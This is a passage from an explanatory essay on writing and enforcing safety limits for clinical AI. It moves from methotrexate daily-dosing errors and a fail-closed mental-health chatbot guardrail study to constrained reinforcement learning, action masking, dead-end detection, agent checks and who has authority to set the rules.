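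Oral methotrexate is a useful example of a drug whose limit is harder to write than it looks. Patients with arthritis take it once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. The rule "Never recommend daily dosing" blocks some correct prescriptions and still allows some dangerous ones.

### Naming the harm

Doctors prescribe methotrexate for several cancers and, in low weekly doses, for autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis. Very few drugs are taken weekly, so doctors, pharmacists and patients sometimes mistake it for a daily drug. Karlen, Oertle and colleagues (2015), in *Too frequent low-dose methotrexate prescriptions*, mention a confusion between "mo", for every morning, and "Mo", for every Monday. They found that 14 of 888 non-cancer inpatients at a Zurich hospital were prescribed the drug too frequently.

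A methotrexate overdose damages the bone marrow and the lining of the mouth and gut. The current American label, the FDA's *Methotrexate tablets, for oral use* (2026), has a boxed warning that accidental daily use has caused deaths. The individual doses need not be large to cause harm. A patient described in *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* took 15 mg, an ordinary weekly dose, on five consecutive days and developed mouth sores and a blistering rash.

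NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* counts cases in which a patient being treated for something other than cancer receives "more than the intended weekly dose". That wording covers daily dosing, the most common cause of the harm. It also covers cases that the term "daily dosing" would miss, such as a patient who takes the drug three times a week or has two prescriptions for it.

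### The facts and the first exception

The simplest version of the rule depends on the drug, the route (by mouth) and the schedule. Hospital ordering software usually has a separate field for each. A language model may instead write "take one tablet each morning with food", which another component then has to convert to a daily schedule.

The exception for cancer adds a fourth fact to check, the reason for the prescription. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety body, has published a recommendation on methotrexate dosing since 2014. ISMP (2024) advises hospitals to make weekly dosing the default in their software and to require a hard stop on every daily order until someone verifies "an appropriate oncologic indication", meaning a cancer for which the treatment is suitable. The 2026 edition of ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals*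 still lists accidental daily methotrexate among the errors to prevent.

The rule is now "never recommend daily oral methotrexate, except for an appropriate cancer indication". Two parts of the exception need more work before software can apply it.

A rule should distinguish a drug's indication, the reason it is prescribed, from the patient's diagnoses. For hospitals whose software cannot impose a hard stop, ISMP recommends that staff query daily orders for oral methotrexate if the patient has no documented cancer diagnosis. But if a woman had breast cancer ten years ago and now has arthritis, staff following this rule would not query a daily order for her arthritis. The exception should depend on the indication, which many records state less clearly than the patient's diagnoses.

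Software also cannot check the word "appropriate" as it stands. According to *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), from the British medicines regulator, cancer regimens vary and can require daily doses. Yet the FDA's current label for methotrexate tablets gives no daily dosage for any cancer. It recommends one dose a week for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, one or two for a lymphoma of the skin, and two to four for non-Hodgkin lymphoma that has returned or resisted treatment. A drafter who relied on the label alone could drop the exception for cancer, but the rule would then block every daily regimen that oncologists use outside the label. If the hospital's oncologists drew up a list of permitted regimens, the software could check the exception without judging what is appropriate.

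### When a fact is missing

Suppose the AI is about to recommend 2.5 mg a day for a patient whose record gives no reason for the drug. The exception doesn't settle this case, because the record doesn't show whether the patient has cancer. Under ISMP's advice, staff must query any daily order without a documented cancer diagnosis, including this one. The rule therefore fails closed, treating a missing diagnosis as if the patient did not have cancer.

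This is easy to justify for methotrexate. If the patient has cancer, a pharmacist can usually confirm it with a phone call, which causes a short delay. If the patient has arthritis, the call may prevent a fatal overdose.

Rule writers need to decide separately how to handle each fact that could be missing. For example, a chatbot might draft the reply "take 15 mg of methotrexate" without a schedule. Many patients would read that as a daily dose, so the cautious choice is to treat a missing schedule as daily and block the reply.

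Failing closed does not protect against a fact that is present but wrong. ISMP's *Call to Action* (2018) describes an elderly man with arthritis who took 2.5 mg of methotrexate twice a week. When he went into hospital with kidney failure, a doctor recorded the dose as twice a day and ordered it. A pharmacist told the doctor that the hospital required a chemotherapy template for daily methotrexate, but did not check whether the man had cancer. The doctor filled in the template. An oncology pharmacist later discovered the mistake and corrected the order, but not the list of medicines the man took at home. The doctor who discharged him copied the twice-daily dose from that list. He took methotrexate twice a day for more than a week at a nursing facility, returned to hospital and died.

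The hospital had a rule for daily methotrexate, and the doctor complied with it. But the staff treated the completed chemotherapy template as proof that the patient had cancer, when it showed only which form the doctor had used.

### When the rule fires

If a hospital cannot program a hard stop for daily oral methotrexate, ISMP (2024) suggests removing "daily" from the drug's frequency choices, so that a prescriber who wants daily dosing has to contact the pharmacy. A clinical AI could similarly withhold the recommendation, state the reason and pass the case to a pharmacist.

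The software should stop and prompt the user to check the order rather than change "daily" to "weekly" and carry on, because an impossible schedule can be a sign that something else in the order is wrong. In another of ISMP's cases, a pharmacy technician who meant to enter metolazone, a diuretic, searched by the first three letters and the strength, and selected methotrexate 2.5 mg daily instead. The patient took it as directed and died less than a month later. Automatically changing the schedule to weekly would still have given this patient a drug that nobody had prescribed instead of the diuretic.

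The drafter must also ensure that the rule does not block a reply the patient urgently needs. If a user writes "I've been taking my methotrexate every day, is that all right?", a crude filter may block any answer that mentions daily methotrexate. The British regulator tells doctors that patients who may have taken too much should seek urgent medical attention. The rule should therefore forbid the AI from recommending daily use but allow it to mention daily use, and should require it to tell users who report an overdose to seek urgent medical attention.

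### Testing the rule on awkward cases

Some patients cannot tolerate a whole week's methotrexate at once. AAFP's *Management of Rheumatoid Arthritis*, a summary for family doctors of advice from the American College of Rheumatology, lists splitting the dose over 24 hours as one solution. A patient on 15 mg a week might take 7.5 mg on Monday evening and 7.5 mg on Tuesday morning. The weekly total is correct, but software could easily classify doses on two consecutive days as daily use.

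Karlen and colleagues tried a different test, searching their hospital's records for planned doses less than a week apart. They found 67 cases and had clinicians and pharmacologists read each patient's record. Only 14 were errors, so a hard stop based on that test would have been wrong about four times in five.

Eleven of the 14 errors were daily prescriptions, which a ban on daily orders would cover. Two others involved more than one prescription, so software that reads each order separately could overlook them. The ban would miss the last error, an order for Monday, Wednesday and Friday that nobody corrected.

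The rule has to limit both the amount and the timing of doses, because a limit on the weekly total alone would not catch every error. The patient who should have had metolazone took 2.5 mg of methotrexate a day, or 17.5 mg a week, which is within the 10 to 25 mg a week that the FDA's label recommends for psoriasis.

One way to do so is to treat each week's tablets as a course and count the tablets from all the patient's orders together. Let T be the total dose in a course, S the time from its first dose to its last, and G the time from the start of one course to the start of the next. Let c be a ceiling set for each disease, such as the label's maximum of 30 mg a week for psoriasis. Unless the prescription matches a listed cancer regimen, the software blocks it if:

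T > c, or S > 24 hours, or G < 7 days

The table compares this version with the simpler one.

| Prescription | Suitable response | "Never daily, except for cancer" | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis, 15 mg once a week | Allow | Allows | Allows |
| Arthritis, 2.5 mg every day | Block | Blocks | Blocks |
| Listed cancer regimen, daily | Allow | Allows | Allows |
| Daily, no reason recorded | Stop and ask | Unclear | Stops and asks |
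| Arthritis, 7.5 mg on Monday evening and Tuesday morning | Allow | Depends on what "daily" means | Allows |
| Arthritis, 5 mg on Monday, Wednesday and Friday | Block | Allows | Blocks |
| Arthritis, 2.5 mg on Monday and Wednesday | Disputed | Allows | Blocks |

The last row is the schedule that the man in ISMP's case was following before he went into hospital. In 2018 ISMP described low doses once or twice a week as normal for most non-cancer uses, but the current label gives only a weekly dose for arthritis. Testing shows this disagreement but doesn't resolve it, so someone with clinical authority has to choose between the two.

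Experts also disagree about split doses. The FDA's label used to allow three doses 12 hours apart each week, but the agency removed that option in 2020. ISMP had received reports of patients who misread the instruction, kept taking a tablet every 12 hours for several days and died. The British regulator removed its advice on dividing the dose because it caused confusion. Yet a guideline quoted on the Japanese blog oiwarheumatology favors divided doses for anyone taking more than 8 mg a week. A drafter could reasonably let the AI suggest a split dose to a doctor, who can explain it and check that the patient has understood, but forbid the AI from suggesting one directly to a patient.

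### Four rules for mental-health chatbots

Methotrexate rules mostly rely on facts a hospital already records, such as the dose. In a conversation about suicide or self-harm, the software has to infer the important facts from what the user writes. In October 2026, Lyu and colleagues published a guardrail for mental-health chatbots that tries to solve this harder problem.

The research team drafted four rules from published guidelines. The two psychology trainees then corrected and finalised them while marking up 94 messages from chatbot users. The rules are:

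- **Crisis resources.** If the user is in crisis, or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911. Advice to "call a crisis line" does not count without one of those numbers.
- **Referral.** If the user's condition is moderate or worse, the reply must suggest a licensed medical or mental-health professional.
- **Medication.** A reply that names a drug must not give a dose of it or instructions for taking it.
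- **Non-reinforcement.** If the conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or affirm the behaviour. It may always acknowledge the user's feelings.

The first two rules depend on severity, which the software calculates. Any one of four signals makes a case a crisis: thoughts of or steps towards harming oneself or someone else, a spike of acute distress, a mention of lethal means, or a question about quantities of medication. Without such a signal, the software grades distress and difficulty in functioning separately as none, mild, moderate or high, and severity is the higher of the two grades.

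When a reply's only fault is a missing referral, the guardrail adds a line suggesting one. If the reply breaks any other rule, the guardrail replaces all of it with a prepared message. The added line and the prepared messages were placeholders that the team did not evaluate, so the study cannot show whether a user would be better off with the replacement.

### Sixteen facts and their default values

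The rules take sixteen facts as input, seven about the user's message and nine about the chatbot's reply. The language model Llama-3.3-70B supplies fifteen of them, and the software determines the sixteenth by searching the reply for "988" or "911". When the model cannot determine a fact, the software fills in a cautious value.

| Facts | Value assumed if undetermined |
|---|---|
| Crisis indicated; acute distress; lethal means mentioned; question about medication quantity | Yes |
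| Level of distress; level of difficulty in functioning | High |
| Context of the conversation | Self-harm |
| Reply contains any crisis resource; contains 988 or 911; suggests a professional | No |
| Reply names a medication; gives a dose; gives instructions for taking it | Yes |
| Reply gives a numeric target; affirms the behaviour | Yes |
| Reply acknowledges the user's emotion | No |

No rule uses the last of these facts, which the software records only for people who review its decisions.

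The researchers, not the trainees, chose this fail-closed policy, which began as a default in the code. They have no evidence about whether it catches crises that a less cautious policy would miss. After measuring its drawbacks, they gave the trainees three options, and in August 2026 the trainees agreed to keep it. The researchers had arranged for the policy to stand if the trainees didn't answer, so the choice was not quite neutral.

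### What the solver proved

The team wrote the rules as logical formulas and used a solver to prove seven properties of them. Five concern severity:

1. Severity is "crisis" exactly when at least one of the four signals is present.
2. Severity is never lower than either of the two grades.
3. Without a crisis signal, severity equals the higher grade.
4. This remains true when both grades are moderate or above.
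5. Without a crisis signal, severity never exceeds "high".

The sixth proof shows that the crisis-resource rule fires exactly when the reply contains no recognised number and either the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm. The seventh confirms the exception for disordered eating.

The team separately ran the rules on all 393,216 possible combinations of facts. Eleven yes-or-no facts can vary freely, which gives 2,048 combinations. The two grades have four levels each, and the conversation can have four contexts. The two facts about crisis resources have only three possible combinations, because a reply that contains 988 also contains a crisis resource. The total is therefore 2,048 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3. Every combination led to exactly one outcome, each rule fired for at least one combination, and a reply passed only if no rule fired.

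Several of the proofs look obvious, and the third makes the fourth and fifth almost redundant. The proofs are more useful after someone edits the rules. Adding a trigger to one rule may accidentally cancel an exception in another, and the solver can recheck the whole set within seconds. Rechecking would also help with the methotrexate rule if a hospital kept adding cancer regimens to it.

### How far the two trainees agreed

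For each of the 94 messages, both trainees independently marked which rules were relevant to judging a reply. Raw agreement can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the other, so the study also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If p is the observed rate of agreement and q the rate expected by chance, then:

κ = (p − q)/(1 − q)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

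| Judgement | Messages on which they agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources relevant | 80 of 94 | 0.589 |
| Referral relevant | 76 of 94 | 0.501 |
| Medication relevant | 93 of 94 | 0.883 |
| Non-reinforcement relevant | 85 of 94 | 0.723 |
| Exact severity | 59 of 94 | 0.512 |

The trainees agreed 85% of the time on crisis resources, but chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement. The medication figure looks excellent but is based on only five messages to which the rule was relevant.

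In an early pilot, the trainees disagreed about whether "harm to self" includes self-injury without any wish to die. One of them decided that it does, and the team added self-harm conversations as a trigger for the crisis-resource rule. Drafters can use such disagreement between raters to find where a rule is ambiguous.

The finished reference set is less of a consensus than the phrase "two clinicians" suggests. The trainees differed in some respect on 53 of the 94 messages. For 52 of those, the more experienced trainee's answer became the official one under a procedure both had accepted beforehand. The same trainee settled, in writing, the four open questions about the rules.

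### Comparison with an AI judge

Developers often use a second language model as a judge, giving it the rules and asking whether a reply breaks them. Lyu and colleagues compared their guardrail with a judge that used the same Llama model and rule text. Both assessed 294 exchanges, each with one user message and one chatbot reply.

They reached the same final outcome on 104 exchanges (35.4%). The judge gave identical verdicts in three repeated runs, so its verdicts were not random. Agreement was 95.2% on the medication rule and 48.6% on the crisis-resource rule.

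Of the 65 replies that contained 988 or 911, the judge faulted 55 for lacking a crisis resource. It still faulted 54 when allowed to write out its reasoning. Yet when the researchers asked the same model only whether the 55 replies contained a recognised resource, it answered yes for 54.

The guardrail made no such errors, but only because it searches the text for the numbers. The judge did not receive the result of that search, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the judge. A developer could easily add the search to a judge. It is better to use ordinary code for any fact that code can establish, and to ask the model only about the rest.

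The judge raised fewer false crisis alarms than the guardrail. Of 81 messages that needed no intervention according to the trainees' marks, the guardrail falsely flagged 39 (48.1%) and the judge 23 (28.4%). Each missed two of the 13 genuine violations, but 13 cases are too few to show which is better at catching them. In a separate group of 50 plainly harmless exchanges, the guardrail blocked 22 replies and the judge blocked four.

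A developer can trace the guardrail's mistakes because, for every blocked reply, the guardrail records which rules fired, on what facts, and which of those facts were defaults. The judge's mistakes give the developer no comparable rule or fact to correct. However, nobody has tested whether the guardrail's records help an independent reviewer find and fix mistakes.

### A revision that blocked more harmless prompts

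After the trainees settled their open questions, the team revised the rules and reworded the questions it asked the model. One change adopted the narrower definition of acute distress, which excludes despair over a breakup. When tested on the messages the trainees had marked, the revised guardrail correctly found no crisis signal in 46 of the 76 messages without one, up from 21, but it detected only 15 of the 18 messages that had one, down from 17.

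The team then tested both versions on 500 new health prompts from a benchmark that measures over-refusal. The prompts sound risky, but most of the safety models that had screened them judged them harmless. The revised version blocked 80 replies (16.0%), up from 30 (6.0%) with the original, although the revision was meant to reduce false alarms.

The researchers could trace the cause of the increase because the guardrail keeps the facts separate from the rules. When they applied the new rules to the old facts, only one of the 500 outcomes changed. When they applied the old rules to the new facts, the guardrail blocked 74 replies. Most of the increase therefore came from the model's answers to the reworded questions.

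In 56 cases, the model changed its answer about acute distress from "no" to undetermined. The fail-closed policy treated each undetermined answer as a "yes", which classified the case as a crisis, and the guardrail blocked all 56 replies.

The policy also changed replies that the guardrail did not block, adding a referral line to 364 of the 500. In 359 of those cases, it did so because the model could not determine a grade for distress or functioning and the policy assumed a high one. Only 56 replies went through unchanged. The researchers conclude that the system is not ready for users.

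They also recalculated the results under two other policies. If the software treated undetermined facts as harmless, it would block 24 replies and leave 471 unchanged. If it sent every case with an undetermined fact for human review, 431 of the 500 would need review. Nearly all of these prompts were harmless, so the results can show how much unnecessary blocking and review a cautious policy causes, but not how many people it protects.

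Failing closed works better for methotrexate than for chatbot messages because a missing diagnosis is fairly unusual and a pharmacist can look it up or ask. Short messages to a chatbot usually omit facts such as the user's ability to function. A chatbot could ask a follow-up question before assuming the worst, but this guardrail assessed only the text of each exchange.

### Correct logic, wrong facts

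The solver's proofs also covered the revised rules, and they were correct. They show that the outcome follows from the rules if the stated facts are true, but they cannot show that a user is in acute distress, just as the hospital's chemotherapy template could not show that its patient had cancer.

The effect of the new self-harm trigger depended heavily on which facts the model extracted. Across the same 294 exchanges, adding the same trigger changed five outcomes with the facts extracted under the earlier wording and 42 with those extracted under the new wording.

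Testing a rule therefore requires testing its inputs separately, by comparing the extracted facts with what a competent person finds in the same conversation. Lyu and colleagues could do this only in part. The trainees had marked which rules were relevant to each message, but not whether each of the sixteen facts was true, and they had not marked the replies at all. The team could independently verify only one fact about the replies, which was whether they included 988 or 911.

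A proof also cannot show that the rules are good. Both trainees belonged to the research team, and another pair might have set different limits. The study measured how the guardrail handled text and did not follow any patients, so it provides no evidence that the rules prevent harm.

It also covered only single exchanges. A user may reveal a danger gradually over ten messages, none of which is alarming alone. The model might then answer "no" to every question about a crisis. In that case the fail-closed policy would not help, because it replaces only the facts the model leaves undetermined.

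## Ways of enforcing a limit in software

A developer who has written a rule still has to decide where in the software to put it. The ban on daily methotrexate for arthritis could go into a language model's instructions, its training, a second model that checks each reply, ordinary code, or the menu of treatments the system chooses from. Some of these places only make a forbidden recommendation less likely, while others rule it out if the facts they rely on are correct. All of them can fail even if nobody attacks the system.

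### Where a rule can sit

The easiest place to set a limit is in the instructions that a language model receives before each conversation. A hospital can add or change a rule such as "never recommend daily methotrexate for arthritis" in a minute. But the instruction only influences the model's output, along with everything else the model has read. Another instruction may conflict with it, such as one to copy the medication list exactly from a discharge letter that contains a mistake. The instruction may also have less effect in a very long conversation, or when the record lists the drug by a brand name.

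Developers can train the model to refuse by rewarding refusals or showing it many examples of good ones. This changes the model itself, so the model keeps refusing even if a hospital forgets to include the instruction. But developers know only how the model behaved in the cases they tested. It may refuse a request in English but comply in Portuguese, or refuse too broadly and not tell a patient that taking methotrexate every day is dangerous. Later training for another purpose can make refusals less reliable. When the medical advice changes, developers have to retrain the model and test it again rather than edit one line.

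A second model can check each draft and block any that it judges to break the rule before the user sees it, as a checking agent does in Google's patient-interviewing system. The checker reads every draft but can misjudge some. If the first model breaks the rule in 1% of its replies and the checker misses 10% of violations, then 0.1% of replies break the rule and reach the user, provided the two models' mistakes are unrelated. But two models trained on similar text may well misread the same cases. If the checker misses half of the violations as a result, the figure rises to 0.5%.

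Ordinary code offers a firmer guarantee because it gives the same answer every time it receives the same drug, schedule and indication. Another component has to extract those facts, and if it gets them wrong, the code's answer can be wrong too, as Lyu and colleagues found with their guardrail. Code also checks only what passes through it. If the hospital adds a feature that writes letters to patients without connecting it to the check, the letters go out unchecked.

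An allow-list goes further if the system can act only by picking an item from the list. The system then cannot prescribe anything else, even by mistake, but it can still pick the wrong item for the patient. The pharmacy technician who selected methotrexate instead of metolazone was using a menu that rightly included both drugs. The list also needs a "none of these" entry, or the system will have to choose the least unsuitable treatment for a patient who needs something else. If the system also writes a message to accompany the prescription, it can still recommend an unlisted drug there.

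Developers can enforce a limit in several places at once. An instruction to the model reduces the number of drafts that break the limit, and code blocks some of the rest. Using both is better than using code alone because a blocked draft usually leaves the user with a less helpful reply.

### A penalty is only a price

A developer could instead lower the score of an unsafe answer and let the system choose the answer with the highest score. Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *CLIN-LLM*, describe a system that diagnoses patients from their symptoms and drafts a treatment. They propose a score that combines quality and safety:

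score = λ × similarity + (1 − λ) × (1 − safety penalties)

Similarity measures how close the answer is in meaning to a reference answer. The penalties cover dangerous drug interactions and breaches of antibiotic guidelines. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much similarity counts relative to safety.

Suppose λ is 0.7. One answer has a similarity of 0.95 and a penalty of 0.3, while another has a similarity of 0.70 and no penalty:

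- With the penalty: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.875
- Without it: 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79

The less safe answer scores higher, as it would with any λ above about 0.55. A bigger penalty helps only up to a point. Even with a penalty of 1, the first answer would score 0.665, which is still higher than the score of a perfectly safe answer with a similarity of 0.50. Similarity is also a poor guide to danger, since "take it once a day" and "take it once a week" differ by one word.

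Hasan and colleagues present this score as a way to evaluate answers, and it needs a reference answer, which a new patient does not have. CLIN-LLM instead protects patients with a separate check after the model drafts a treatment. Code compares the draft with antibiotic rules and a database of drug interactions, then revises it or flags it for a pharmacist. The system made 67% fewer unsafe antibiotic suggestions than GPT-5, but it did not eliminate them.

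The check also covers only the errors its rules describe. One of the paper's sample patients is a 25-year-old man who is vomiting blood, which can be an emergency. The system suggested omeprazole, a bland diet and a follow-up in four to six weeks, and the clinician judged this "appropriate". When the same symptoms were entered as an ordinary sentence, the system did advise urgent care. A filter for antibiotics and drug interactions would not stop the first answer, because the error is the missing advice to seek urgent care.

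### Budgets for harm

Some clinical AI learns a treatment policy, which assigns a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, to every condition a patient might be in. Game-playing software can learn a policy by trial and error, but experimenting on patients this way would be unethical, so developers usually train clinical AI on records of what doctors did and what happened next.

The standard way to add safety is a constrained Markov decision process, which is the full form of the limit on average harm that Zhao criticises. At each step t the patient is in a state s, such as a set of vital signs and test results, and the software chooses an action a, such as a dose. The action brings a reward r if the patient benefits and a cost c if something unsafe happens. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the task as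 finding the policy that will:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

E is the average over everything that might happen, γ is a number up to 1 that can make later events count for less, and d is the budget for harm.

Suppose each patient gets one dose, a forbidden dose counts as 1 and any other dose as 0, and the limit d is 0.001. The software can then give forbidden doses to 10 of every 10,000 patients and still satisfy the constraint exactly.

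The software also has an incentive to use up the budget. For each violation, many algorithms subtract a penalty from the reward. They raise the penalty when the policy exceeds its budget and lower it when the policy is under budget. If the budget is ten forbidden doses and the policy gives only five, the penalty for the next one falls. If the software estimates that a forbidden dose would help some patients, it will tend to keep giving them until it reaches ten.

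Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the software cannot distinguish between 100 of the 10,000 patients and predicts that the forbidden dose would help them all equally. The budget allows ten doses, so the software can give each of these patients a one-in-ten chance of receiving one, which a hospital would find hard to explain to them.

With a budget of zero, the constraint is in theory a ban, because costs cannot be negative and so nothing can offset a violation. In practice, the software has to estimate the costs from records, and learning algorithms may satisfy their constraints only approximately.

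*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a constrained process to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The method limits safety costs on average across patients. It adds a "guardian", a classifier that keeps the policy close to combinations of patient and treatment found in the records. This is guaranteed only with high probability, so some exceptions are possible. A model built on old records estimated that the policy would reduce mortality by 78% compared with the doctors' decisions, but it would take a trial to show whether patients do better.

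A stricter budget could limit the average harm in the worst cases instead of in all cases. In the earlier example, software that kills one patient in a thousand has an average harm of 0.1 when a death counts as 100. Across the worst 1% of cases, the average is 10, so the software would fail a limit of 0.1 on that group. Software that kills one patient in 100,000 would still pass.

Zhao doubts that limits on average harm are always enough for rare, severe violations, and also advises against expressing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, "because optimization can trade them away". This advice is right for any exclusion that a hospital means to be absolute. Limits on average harm are reasonable for harms that a hospital already accepts at some rate, such as mild side effects.

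### Removing the forbidden action

The alternative is to remove forbidden actions before the software chooses. Let A be the set of all actions, F(s) the ones forbidden in state s, and Q(s, a) the software's estimate of how well the patient will do after action a. The software then picks:

the a in A that is not in F(s) and has the highest Q(s, a)

If the dose is in F(s), the software gives it to none of the 10,000 patients, however high its estimate. Programmers call this action masking. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes it as filtering out actions that are invalid for the current state before the algorithm selects one. The patient's recorded state still has to be right. If the record omits a pregnancy, the mask will leave in drugs it should have removed.

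*VAM* (2026), a study that uses chess, explains that a finite penalty discourages a forbidden move, but the best policy never chooses it only as the penalty grows without limit. Penalties also make learning harder. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues that they mix something known, whether an action is permissible, with something uncertain, how well it will turn out. The software has to infer a rule from noisy results when its developers already knew the rule. Developers still use penalties when they cannot work out in advance which actions to remove.

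Another approach, shielding, lets the software choose first and then corrects a choice that breaks a rule. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) contrasts shielding with masking for factories. In medicine, the correction is itself a treatment decision. For example, cutting an excessive dose to the maximum means prescribing the maximum dose, which may also be wrong if the drug was a mistake. Similarly, masking can remove every action, so the developer has to specify what happens then, such as a call to a doctor.

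*IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends six settings for mechanical ventilators, including the size of each breath and the concentration of oxygen. Clinicians divided the numerical settings into ranges, which gave 26,880 possible combinations. The team removed every combination that did not appear in patient records, leaving 1,870, or about 7%. They reasoned that doctors avoid dangerous combinations, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen, so these would be missing from the records.

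Yousuf and colleagues point out that the software cannot judge combinations it has never seen and might overestimate their value, so removing them is sensible. But the records show only what doctors did. A combination may be missing because it is dangerous or because nobody thought of it, and one that doctors used by mistake stays on the list. The team also used the same list for every patient, so a combination that is safe for one patient remains available for another it would harm.

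Their experiments also revealed a problem with having the system choose ranges. A ventilator needs exact numbers, so a fixed rule or a clinician has to pick a value within each range. The resulting settings can differ from those in the records, even though every range was on the list, and the software's predictions for them may be very uncertain. The team therefore also adapted its algorithms to choose exact values directly. A limit should apply to the final instruction sent to the machine, since a later step can undo an earlier check.

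Some limits depend on what has already happened. Doctors cap the lifetime amount of certain cancer drugs that a patient may receive, so a dose that was safe in March may be too much in June. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method that tracks how much of the limit remains and removes any action after which no policy could stay within it, so the software doesn't reach a point where every option breaks the limit.

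Masking cannot ensure that a permitted action turns out well. A patient may deteriorate between decisions even if the software obeys every rule. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients whose condition changes continuously. For sepsis, it tracks blood lactate, a warning sign, separately from the measure of success. Of the four earlier benchmarks the paper compares with its own, one partly covered safety over the whole course of treatment, and the other three did not cover it.

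### Medical dead-ends

All these methods need someone to say which actions are forbidden. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried to learn this from patient records in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They define a dead-end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next, and their method looks for treatments that are likely to lead to one. They argued that records may contain enough evidence to warn against a bad treatment even when there isn't enough to show which treatment is best.

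If a treatment has probability p of leading to a dead-end or immediate death, the policy may choose it with probability at most 1 − p. For example, if p is 80%, the policy may choose the treatment at most 20% of the time. This rule bans a treatment completely only if it is certain to lead to death.

Taken literally, the condition permits a great deal of harm. If a treatment carried an 80% risk for each of 100 patients, the policy could give it to 20 of them, and 16 of those would be expected to die or reach a dead-end. At a 50% risk, it could treat 50 patients, and 25 would be expected to die or reach a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues adapted the condition from work on software that explores an unfamiliar environment, where occasionally trying a risky action has some value. They meant it to narrow the options that doctors consider, and did not propose choosing patients' treatments at random.

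The team trained and tested the method on the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Doctors had 25 treatment choices, which combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network estimated the risk of death after each treatment, and another estimated the chance of recovery. A treatment got a red flag if the estimated risk of death was at least 25% and the estimated chance of recovery was no more than 75%, so a flagged treatment was often far from certain to be fatal.

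The method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. These results do not show that the flagged treatments caused the deaths. Doctors give the most aggressive treatments to the sickest patients, so a treatment can look deadly because of who receives it. A condition may also look hopeless in old records because nobody had yet tried a treatment that works, such as beta-blockers for heart failure. Fatemi and colleagues had not validated the method at another hospital, and they warned against using its flags as a "binary treat/don't treat decision".

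Two of the same researchers later revised the method with another colleague. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) argued that the original could be too optimistic because it used the average expected outcome of each treatment. Their version uses the average of the worst outcomes. On records of 6,188 patients, it raised warnings an average of 10 hours earlier than the original. It also better separated patients who died from those who survived, scoring 0.79 against the original's 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. More cautious versions also tend to raise more false alarms among patients who recover.

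The later paper mainly presents the method as an early-warning system. This is better than using it to ban treatments, because a doctor can examine the patient and dismiss a false alarm, while a mask built from the same estimates would silently remove treatments that some patients need.

### Checks between an agent's steps

A clinical agent is software in which a language model carries out a series of steps, such as searching a patient's record, looking up a guideline and drafting an order. A filter on the agent's final message can't stop an order the agent has already sent to the pharmacy.

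Zheng, Chua and colleagues, in *From Guardrails to Compilers*, propose a layer of software beneath the agent that turns each request into a plan and places checks between the steps. Their example is a patient with bowel cancer that has spread and has a mutation in the KRAS gene. The drug cetuximab does not help patients with such mutations, but a language model may suggest it. When a doctor asks about treatment options, the layer first fetches the genetic result and the medication list. The model then drafts some options, and a fixed rule checks them for the forbidden combination of mutation, drug class and recommendation. If the rule finds it, the layer replaces the recommendation with a warning and logs the event.

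The layer can also refuse outright or ask a clinician to confirm. The planner may skip or reorder minor checks to save time, but never a check for a contraindication. Most checks are database lookups, which take little time compared with running the language model.

Zheng and colleagues would make only the clearest parts of medical guidelines absolute. Cancer doctors sometimes have good reasons to depart from the rest, for instance when a patient has run out of standard treatments. A clinician could override one of these softer rules by signing the decision and recording a reason, which would distinguish a deliberate exception from a software failure in the log.

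The paper states that safety would hold "by construction", which is true only if the rules and the data are correct. The laboratory may have misread the mutation, or a kidney result may be weeks old when the agent recommends metformin. Some cancer guidelines change several times a year, so a rule written a few months ago may forbid what is now the standard treatment. A programmer may also have made a mistake when turning the guideline into code. Zheng and colleagues suggest running each set of rules on the records of past patients and counting how often it wrongly blocks or wrongly allows a recommendation.

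They have not built the system, so there are no such counts yet. They propose first testing a small version, with one class of rules, on real work in a cancer clinic or an intensive care unit to measure the burden it adds and the problems it catches.

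## Who has the authority to set the limits

Software enforces bad rules as well as good ones, so it matters who writes them. In the United States, a legislature, a federal regulator, a hospital or the AI's developer may forbid a clinical AI to recommend something, each on a different basis. Authority over clinical AI became a public dispute in Utah in April 2026, when most members of the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions.

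### Legislatures

Legislatures have the widest power, because they decide what counts as practising medicine and who may do it. Between January and mid-October 2025, 47 American states introduced more than 250 bills on health AI, and 21 states enacted 33 of them, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2025).

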